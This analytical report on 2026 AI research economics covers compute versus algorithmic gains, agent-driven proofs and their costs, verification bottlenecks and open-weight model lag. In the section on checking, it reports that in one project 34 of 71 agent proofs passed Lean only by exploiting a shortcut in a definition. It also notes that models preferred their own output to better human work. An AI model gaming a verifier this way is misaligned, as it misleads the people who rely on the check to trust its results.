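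They first took a small transformer and removed or replaced one modern component at a time, such as its optimizer or the way it tracks word order. Most components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the components and the transformer itself made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

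They then trained models of several sizes and compared the slopes of their error curves. A transformer with all its later improvements removed had nearly the same slope as a modern one, so those improvements help about equally at any size. The LSTM's error fell more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one error level and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute used to train 2023 models gives a factor of 352.

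The other large gain came from changing how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data as models got larger. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. Together with the switch to transformers, it made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

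If they are right, a group that trains small models gained much less from the methods published between 2012 and 2023 than a frontier lab did. At 10^16 operations, they estimate that better algorithms gave only about a 20-fold gain, while ten years of better chips gave about 32-fold. They also warn that a method may look unimpressive, or even harmful, until someone tries it at scale.

The main weakness is that their own evidence comes from small experiments. Their largest transformer had about 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated its curve very far to reach 2023 compute. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the factor of 352 considerably, and they acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes in slope across published models and judged their effect negligible.

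*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding but offers another possible reason for it. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because compute was growing, and might have found different ones if it had not. If so, small models may have more room for improvement than past results suggest.

Small runs can also miss the benefit of a change that solves a problem found only in large runs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* measured a 3.7-fold gain from model improvements between 2019 and 2025, using runs of up to 10^19 operations. It argues that these improvements were mainly valuable for keeping very large runs stable and within memory and bandwidth limits, which its small runs barely test.

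### How much compute past advances needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the compute used to develop 36 innovations that went into training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models, or their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

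All the experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations, which an H100 could now do in about two days for roughly $90. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they compute the same result more efficiently and checking that doesn't require training a model. Some of these still need many chips at once. ZeRO, which splits the optimizer's stored numbers across many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

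Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, examined whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. He concluded that limits alone probably would not slow it dramatically. About half of the innovations he studied would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A limit of eight H100 GPUs would also have allowed about half.

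This is encouraging for small groups, but eight H100s is still about six times what the typical academic in the 2024 survey had. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number needed also grew about 2.5-fold a year, while price-performance improved by only about 1.3-fold. If that growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, or about $2.2 million at the prices used earlier.

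Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed each method at scale, so they are consistent with the view that small groups can find methods but need large groups to confirm them. He also counts every innovation equally, but in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, two changes account for most of the gain. A group that can make half the discoveries may therefore make much more or much less than half the progress.

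Small experiments revealed one of the two largest changes but helped mislead developers about the other. By one estimate, the transformer's advantage was already about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and its inventors could see that advantage on one machine with eight GPUs. The 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data came partly from small models, and developers who followed it trained several large models on too little text before the 2022 study corrected it.

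### Cheap ways to predict large models

Tuning small experiments much harder can make them more reliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues from Meta and New York University trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked their predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but predicted poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

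Small models need careful tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best achievable error, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. When researchers compare two methods on tiny models with little tuning, the result may depend mostly on which method happened to get good settings.

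The extra tuning is feasible because compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in step. One run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or about 65,000 at 4 million. Lourie and colleagues tested this approach on whether a transformer should normalise its numbers before or after each layer's main calculation, a question that took the field nearly three years to settle. They trained about 1,500 models with less compute than five runs at a billion parameters would use and concluded, like the rest of the field, that normalising before is better.

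The researchers already knew the answer, though, and their evidence was mixed. When they assumed that both designs would eventually reach the same minimum error, normalising before stayed ahead. When they let the minimum differ, normalising after appeared to do better at sizes beyond those they had tested. The estimated minimum varied widely from one sample of runs to another, so they trust the curves only up to about a tenfold increase in size. Their method also requires the training data to stay the same, so a group can't use it to predict whether a new dataset will help a large model.

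Other tools have similar limits. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tested methods that use small training runs to choose a model's size for a run with ten times the compute. One popular way of fitting the Chinchilla law failed on OpenCLIP, a model that handles images and text, because it relied on a fixed rule for estimating compute.

Small groups use these tools anyway because they have little choice. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes an attempt to match a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for under $5,090 on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card. Its developers trained five models with 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters to estimate how much compute a variant of Muon would save in a longer run. They say the estimate assumes the saving stays the same beyond the sizes and training lengths they tested. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary Muon's advantage fell from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold as models grew over a similar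 range of sizes.

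## What large token budgets buy when AI agents do the research

In 2026, research groups and AI companies ran agents on budgets from a few hundred dollars to several million. The table compares seven of these runs, with the largest known budget first. Lean, in the last column, is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written as code. Writing a proof in this form, whether people or agents do it, is called formalization.

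For runs where developers published only a count of output tokens, the cost covers output alone, at the current list price of $40 per million tokens. The full cost would be higher, since output made up only about 40% of the hourly cost calculated earlier for an agent on Fable 5.2.

| Goal | Agents | Output tokens | Time | Cost to a customer | Result | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 | 130 billion | 88 hours | Several million to about $10 million | Proof for the version with an outside force | Lean, 17 more hours |
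| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens | 6 billion | 11 days | $240,000 (output only) | Computer-checked proof of a known theorem | Lean |
| Open-ended theory in several fields | Thousands over all runs | Not counted | A few weeks | Over $15,000 metered, $800 a month paid | 45 potential papers, 8 laboratory proposals | Agents, some Lean, people in part |
| Ten open problems | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About $2,000 in total | Ten new results | Lean |
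| Zeros of the zeta function | About 60 | 31 million | 1.5 days for the successful session | $1,240 (output only) | Proven share raised from 41.6% to 67.2% | Four mathematicians, Lean |
| Faster training of a small model | 1 | Not reported | 2 days | Roughly $240 with GPU time | 20 improvements | Test on a larger model |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Up to six weeks | Unknown | Proof | Lean |

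### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof does not cover the version without a force, which is what most people mean by the problem.

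OpenAI divided its agents into groups, some trying to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others that they break down. Agents in a group could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Early on, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the other groups. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had received ideas this way.

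Staff also had a hint about where to spend the budget. They began on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI later traced the rumours to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked together for about a year with Claude and Codex, and by mid-August had proved that solutions can break down under a smooth force in the Euler equations and one other system. So two mathematicians with agents had come fairly close before the ten thousand agents started, although Alpöge may have had access to models that weren't public.

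If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens, or 150,000 an hour, five times the output in the hourly mix used earlier. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The output tokens alone would cost a customer $5.2 million at current list prices. The outside estimate in the table, which Gusev and Bernal Neira pass on, also counts input tokens and includes a guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was near $1 million.

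*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that the run took 6.5 × 10^23 operations and $2.7 million of inference. At the chip speed used earlier, a university group with four A100s would need about 66 years to do that many operations, even if OpenAI gave it the model.

### Hard problems at low cost

Most of the solved problems with usable data took far less. Binder could estimate the compute for nine others, which averaged 2.7 × 10^19 operations, or about $110. The same four A100s could do that in a day. He calls these estimates highly uncertain, because labs do not publish the compute they use and only sometimes publish figures that can stand in for it.

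Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes the run with the best public record. The run's target was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and holds that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In August a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The staff member told it to try again, and this time it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. They proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, which falls short of the full hypothesis but improves on the previous best of 41.6%.

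Two of the subagents developed the key ideas and 13 others contributed to them. Another 30, half the total, tried to develop ideas and failed, 13 only checked arguments, and two helped write the paper. The staff member mostly sent encouragement. The proof also relied heavily on years of published work by mathematicians, which the token budget did not have to cover.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Finding all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in tokens at the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized the proofs. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took the $2,000 as the cost of each problem, though OpenAI gives it as the total. He also pointed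 out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

That omission matters for nearly all these prices, since a list of successes makes research look cheaper than it is. Still, there have been many successes. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the past six months, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025.

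Willison notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens looking for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and told the model not to go after easy finds. That is more than the cheap proofs cost and less than Navier–Stokes. Claude found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

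### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a personal blog post, notes that he has not said how much of Anthropic's computing power he used.

*AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) puts the finished proof at 17 million lines of Lean, which allows a rough estimate of part of its cost. When Anthropic used agents to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s, they wrote 13 million lines with six billion output tokens, or about 460 tokens a line. At that rate, the Riemann code would have taken nearly 8 billion tokens, worth about $310,000 at list prices. This estimate leaves out the search for the proof, but it may also be too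 high, because Alpöge later said that he had made the proof much longer than necessary.

If it is roughly right, so is the blog's title. Gusev and Bernal Neira got about $3,750 of metered use from each $200 subscription in four weeks. At that rate, the Lean code alone would have taken more than 80 subscriptions for a month, though a tidier proof might need far fewer.

An expert also directed how the budget was used. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two methods from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right version of that setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline begins on 6 October with a result that OpenAI had announced and ends on 16 November, so the input included a rival's public result.

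### What $800 a month bought

Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work on optimization at Purdue University, tested what AI agents could do on ordinary subscriptions without scientific direction. They paid for two Claude and two ChatGPT plans at $200 each and ran everything on one machine. Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

The two researchers first described the scope, which could be a single topic or a whole field. They then gave the agents papers, software and permission to get more of both. Finally, they asked for original and correct contributions and told the agents not to stop. In the prompt, they required an agent with no memory of the work to review every result, and asked for a formal proof or a second computation wherever possible. They later prompted the agents to turn their notes into papers, but corrected none of the science.

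The agents produced 45 potential papers in five areas of theory, mostly optimization. Of these, 22 are complete drafts, nine share one long summary document and 14 exist only as notes. In a sixth area, catalysis, they wrote eight proposals for laboratory experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira judge most of the output to be solid research of ordinary importance, although a few drafts claim to settle published conjectures.

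The researchers have read only part of the agents' output and found no major scientific error in that part. The agents did find errors in their own work. They had built a method for certifying lower bounds in optimization problems and first reported success on 269 of 289 test models. A later agent found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. After repairs, only 188 of the old bounds survived, and a new run certified 203. Some of the other results passed Lean's checks, but the researchers have not yet confirmed that the statements in Lean match the claims in the drafts.

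A full review of the 53 items would take one person more than seven months at three working days each, and the researchers think three days is probably too short. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, three days cost about $1,400. The tokens cost roughly $280 per item at metered prices and $15 at the subscription price, so careful human review would cost about five times as much as the tokens at metered prices and 90 times as much at the subscription price.

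The pair were still token-starved by the test given earlier, since they would have used the models more if they could. They estimate that the agents spent most of the calendar time waiting for usage caps to reset, and writing up a body of results took more tokens than obtaining it. But more tokens would also have lengthened their queue of unread papers.

The low price may not last or be available to everyone. One provider repeatedly reset its caps during those weeks, so the plans gave more than usual. Researchers who must pay metered prices for privacy reasons or under their institution's rules would have paid about 19 times as much.

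### Automated experiments in machine learning

Theory suits agents because a proof needs no equipment, whereas experiments on AI models need GPUs as well as tokens. The best-known small example of agents running such experiments is the one mentioned earlier, in which Karpathy's autoresearch system ran 700 experiments in two days. According to Kahn, the agent could change a 630-line program that trained a small language model, and it had one number to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. It found 20 changes that made training faster. Applied together to a larger but still fairly small model, they cut training time by 11%.

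That is a success rate of about 3%, close to the 5% assumed in the earlier arithmetic about good and bad ideas. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, reported a 19% gain from only 37 experiments on his company's data, so the number of experiments is a poor guide to the size of the gain. There is more room for improvement when the starting point has not been tuned.

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods for automatically searching model designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments.

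The 700 experiments averaged about four minutes each if they ran one after another. At the rates used earlier, running an agent for two days costs about $140 in tokens, and renting one H100 for the same time costs about $100. If each run needed 64 times as much compute, as the largest model in the optimizer study did, the token bill would barely change, but the GPU bill would rise to about $6,100 and the work would take four months on a single H100. So a large token budget helps a group with few GPUs use them well, but it doesn't let the group run the large experiments.

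Google's ScientistTwo attempts the whole research cycle. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that it improved on the published method in 86 of 107 machine learning problems. They put the average cost at about $3,800 a problem for the 33 tasks with cost data. Nine people rated 33 of its papers about as good as accepted conference papers. Each problem came with a dataset and a program to score answers, which most research questions lack.

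### Whether more tokens buy more results

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite studies of fixed models to support their claim that larger token budgets let models solve harder problems. They also place their own runs and the Navier–Stokes proof on a single curve that rises from incremental results to famous theorems.

The 2026 runs fit that idea but do not test it, because they used different models on different problems. OpenAI also switched to a newer version of its model partway through, and it has not reported how far a thousand agents would have got in the same 88 hours. The closest comparison is between the Euler proof, which took about 5,000 agent-hours, and Navier–Stokes, which took 880,000. But Navier–Stokes is probably a harder problem, and the agents that solved it had the Euler proof to start from.

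The quality of the model may matter more than the number of tokens. Terminal-Bench Science consists of 70 tasks from real research, such as analysing data and running simulations. Gusev and Bernal Neira report scores of 10% for Claude Opus 4.8, 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 53% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra, all released in 2026. A group with only the weakest of these models probably could not make up the difference by running it for longer. OpenAI worked on Navier–Stokes with a model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. At the time, nobody outside the company could buy access to that model.

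Agents that work together badly can also waste a large budget. Anthropic's first attempts at formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The agents succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that maps which statements depend on which, so each agent can see what to prove next. On the same platform, agents using three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize a smaller theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

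Much of the spending goes on problems that the agents don't solve. OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens across everything it attempted that week. Willison priced them at $15 million, and more than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Another 2026 project screened 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 possible solutions. People graded 200 of these and found 63 correct but only 13 meaningful, or about one meaningful solution for every 15 graded. Most of the 13 were already in the literature.

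### Where agents fall short of researchers

Epoch AI tests models on the work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, an average of 65% of the available marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models, and none met the standard expected of an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

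In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a fault that limits the benefit of extra tokens. If one attempt in ten is good enough, a group that runs ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one good one. But if nobody can tell which it is and the model picks at random, the group still ends up with a good answer only 10% of the time.

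The tasks come from one organisation, which graded them by hand against its own standard, so they may not represent research elsewhere. Scores are also rising fast. Still, the result agrees with Karpathy's experience. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he advises researchers to remove themselves from the process wherever success can be clearly measured, but expects weaker gains elsewhere.

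### Checking as the scarce input

Checking limits research more in some fields than in others. In mathematics, AI agents with enough tokens can do much of the checking. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses a rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a research paper takes 20 times as much work per page, a person would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's 166-page proof. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and OpenAI may have run many agents at once, but the time saved is still very large.

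Checking a solution can still cost more than finding it. Binder estimates that formalizing a solution took an average of $940 of compute across 49 problems, compared with $110 to find one, though the two averages cover different sets of problems. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, expects such tools to reduce referees' work.

People still have to check that a formal statement means what was intended. In one 2026 project, 34 of 71 proofs passed Lean only because the agents had exploited a shortcut in a definition. A mathematician can catch this by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Without a formal proof, experts still have to check the answer. In February, OpenAI (2026) thought one of its answers to a set of research problems was probably correct, but changed its mind after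 mathematicians analysed it. Automatic checkers also need experts to write them. Epoch AI says the main cost of its collection of open mathematical problems is paying mathematicians to devise the problems and write the programs that check answers.

A correct proof may also teach people very little. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library have full confidence in the Riemann proof. But Alpöge has not released a version for people to read, and says that one would run to about 60,000 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, is withholding the money until mathematicians understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026)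 goes further and argues that human understanding is the real product of mathematics and theorems are a by-product. The Lean code is enough for someone who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true, but anyone who wants to use the proof's ideas on another problem has to find them first. Agents may help with that too.

In fields without formal proof, groups can spend tokens on agents that review other agents' work. Agents are not obviously worse at this than people, who in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. But models tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges that was equivalent to only about two independent votes. If every reviewer misses 30% of errors, nine independent reviewers would together miss about 0.002%, while a panel equivalent to two would miss about 9%.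 Reviewers from different developers, and checks that rerun the calculations, should help more than extra copies of one model.

Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that experts check a random sample of the results that agents have accepted and publish the error rate. Checking 15 of their own 53 items would take 45 working days, instead of 160 for all of them. If none of the 15 had a serious error, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about a fifth of all the items had one. That may be enough to decide whether to read the collection, but not to rely on a particular paper in it.

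Experimental science is also limited by laboratory capacity. Nobody has yet run any of the eight catalysis programmes that the agents proposed, and more tokens would produce more proposals without adding capacity to test them. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, suggests that proposals are already outpacing experiments. Respondents estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk.

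Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced, but for many, checking has not used up the gain. These figures are self-reported, and a longer backlog of untested ideas could come from having more ideas as well as from slower testing. Even so, a scientist with a growing backlog probably needs laboratory time, patients or samples more than a larger token budget.

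## How long a lead in compute lasts

A group that buys tokens can run only the models that somebody sells or gives away, and some of the largest results of 2026 came from models that outsiders could not yet buy. How much that matters depends on how soon outsiders get equally good models. Gundlach and colleagues offer the most exact theory of that delay. The closest thing to a test of their theory is the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models, which companies offer only as a service.

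### Why a bigger budget buys less and less

Gundlach and colleagues start from a scaling law fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla results:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and C is the number of operations in its training run. More compute reduces the first term, but no training can remove the remaining error of 1.7.

Doubling C multiplies that removable error by 2^−0.155, which cuts it by about a tenth. At 10^20 operations the removable error is 0.85, and one doubling cuts it by 0.087. Ten doublings later it is 0.29, and the next doubling cuts it by only 0.030 but takes 1,024 times as much additional compute as the first. Halving the removable error takes about 90 times the compute.

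Better chips and algorithms together make a fixed budget go 3.9 times further each year, as described earlier. The largest developers also increased their spending about 3.6-fold a year between 2010 and 2022. That estimate divides the growth in compute for the biggest training runs, about fivefold a year, by the 1.4-fold annual gain from hardware. In the model, a leader's effective compute therefore grows about 14-fold a year (3.9 × 3.6).

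### A fixed budget against a growing one

Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 operations. One keeps spending $1,000 on each year's model, and the other raises its budget 3.57-fold every year. After t years the gap in their loss is:

ΔL = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

| Years | Growing budget | Removable error, fixed budget | Removable error, growing budget | Gap | Years until the fixed budget reaches the leader's level |
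|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 3 | $45,600 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 5 | $581,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 4.7 |
| 10 | $338 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9.3 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years, calculated as ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57), and by year ten it has more than halved. The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent, which is 0.155 here. With 0.057, the value from OpenAI's older scaling law, the gap peaks after roughly a decade.

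I added the last column, which I calculated from the same formula. The follower's delay grows by about 11 months every year, even as the gap in error shrinks, because the leader's later improvements are tiny but still take the follower years to match. If the leader instead had a constant multiple of the follower's compute, the delay would be constant. It would be four years for the 240-fold gap between a lab researcher and an academic.

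The leader's spending can't grow at this rate for long, because by year 20 it would reach $114 trillion, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. When that growth slows, the gap in error closes sooner.

The data only partly fit the formula. For models with 7 billion parameters, which were at the frontier around 2023, it predicts the largest gap around 2027. On a standard knowledge test, the largest gap so far came in 2023–2024.

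### Which abilities converge

Loss is hard to interpret, and the choice of measure can decide the answer. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, proved that the gap always closes eventually on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%. On a measure without a ceiling, it closes only if the score grows more slowly than log(log C), which hardly grows at all. (Using natural logarithms, it rises from 3.8 to 4.1 as compute goes from 10^20 to 10^26 operations.)

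A lead can shrink on one measure of an ability and grow on another. Suppose a task needs many steps in a row, and the model fails at each with probability ε. The longest task it finishes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. A leader with a 1% failure rate manages about 69 steps, and a follower with 2% manages about 35. If both improve tenfold, the difference in failure rates shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.1, but the leader now manages about 690 steps and the follower about 350. If both keep improving like this, the difference will soon hardly matter to someone who wants each hour of an agent's work to be correct, but it will matter more and more to someone who wants to leave an agent alone for a month.

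Chess engines may keep improving for a long time, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. A lead in compute therefore no longer helps someone who only wants to beat human players.

Fogelson and colleagues exclude competitions in which only rank counts, where an advantage too small to matter otherwise can still win the whole prize. Competition to make a discovery first often works this way, so the proof about tests with ceilings doesn't settle whether a lead in research lasts.

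### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight developers usually have smaller budgets than the leading closed labs, and anyone can test their models, so their lag behind those labs gives an idea of how long a lead lasts. Estimates of this lag range from three to ten months.

Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and recalculates the index. It counts the open model as having caught up with the closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples.

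That rule is generous. If the open model's own score had to be higher, the average lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in late May, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 when it came out on 18 November 2025, so by the strict rule the lag on 28 May was at least 191 days.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that open-weight models were three months behind closed ones on 3 December. He used a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and looked for the first day a public closed model had matched the open model's score. The open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model on 3 December, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

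Raschka's rule is close to Epoch AI's strict one, so the fair comparison is between Raschka's three months and Epoch AI's six. Timing explains part of the difference, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI's average includes the long waits between releases, while Raschka's figure comes from a month after a strong release. The indexes also differ, so the two numbers don't show that the lag has halved.

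Open-weight models' lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index in October 2026, and the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4, which scored 157 and came out in March, and two April models, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The estimate came before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

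In its own tests in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open model was about four months behind closed models on narrow tasks and seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. The lag had previously been six to ten months. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap was broadly unchanged. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither finished the hardest one.

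| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability, one day | 3 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Public tests probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests than closed developers do. Developers are unlikely to have tuned their models to a research group's unusual problem, so the longer lag may be more relevant for such a group.

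None of these estimates suggests that open models are about to catch up with closed ones or fall too far behind to compete. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months in early 2026. Individual models took longer to match in the early years. According to SemiAnalysis, open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, and DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o that December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

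### How followers catch up

Followers learn from what leaders publish. The transformer, the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, and Muon all spread this way. Gundlach and colleagues model this by giving every developer the full 2.8-fold yearly gain from better algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues call that a simplification, since labs keep some methods secret. If followers got only half the gain on a logarithmic scale, the gap between the two developers above would peak at 0.34 instead of 0.20, and after ten years it would be 0.21 instead of 0.09. As long as some progress is shared, the gap eventually closes, but it stays larger for much longer.

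Followers who only want to use a good model benefit most from falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues assume that prices fall ninefold a year, which would let a user with a fixed budget per token run a model nine times as large each year. Under the Chinchilla recipe, training a model nine times as large takes 81 times the compute. The leaders' effective compute grows only 14-fold a year, so the user soon reaches the best model on sale and is then limited by what the labs choose to sell. For work that does not need the best model, open models are already much cheaper. Epoch AI calculated in May that $300 a day bought about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

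A follower also needs less compute because it knows what works. Total R&D compute spending is better evidence of this than the share that goes to final training runs. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so a rival that knew the exact recipe could in principle skip most of the rest. But MiniMax and Z.ai, which were following, also spent most of their R&D compute on things other than final runs, either because they could not skip the experiments or because they were running different ones. In total, OpenAI's R&D compute budget was 23 times Z.ai's, and a little over a year later Z.ai had the best open-weight model in Barry's comparison.

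Distillation lets a follower copy some of what it cannot work out itself, by training on a stronger model's answers to many questions. This is far cheaper than reinforcement learning from scratch, in which a model must find good solutions by trial and error. At Fable 5.2's list price, ten billion output tokens would cost $400,000, less than 0.2% of Z.ai's yearly R&D compute spending. But a follower can distil only models it can query, and a lab can close accounts it suspects of distillation.

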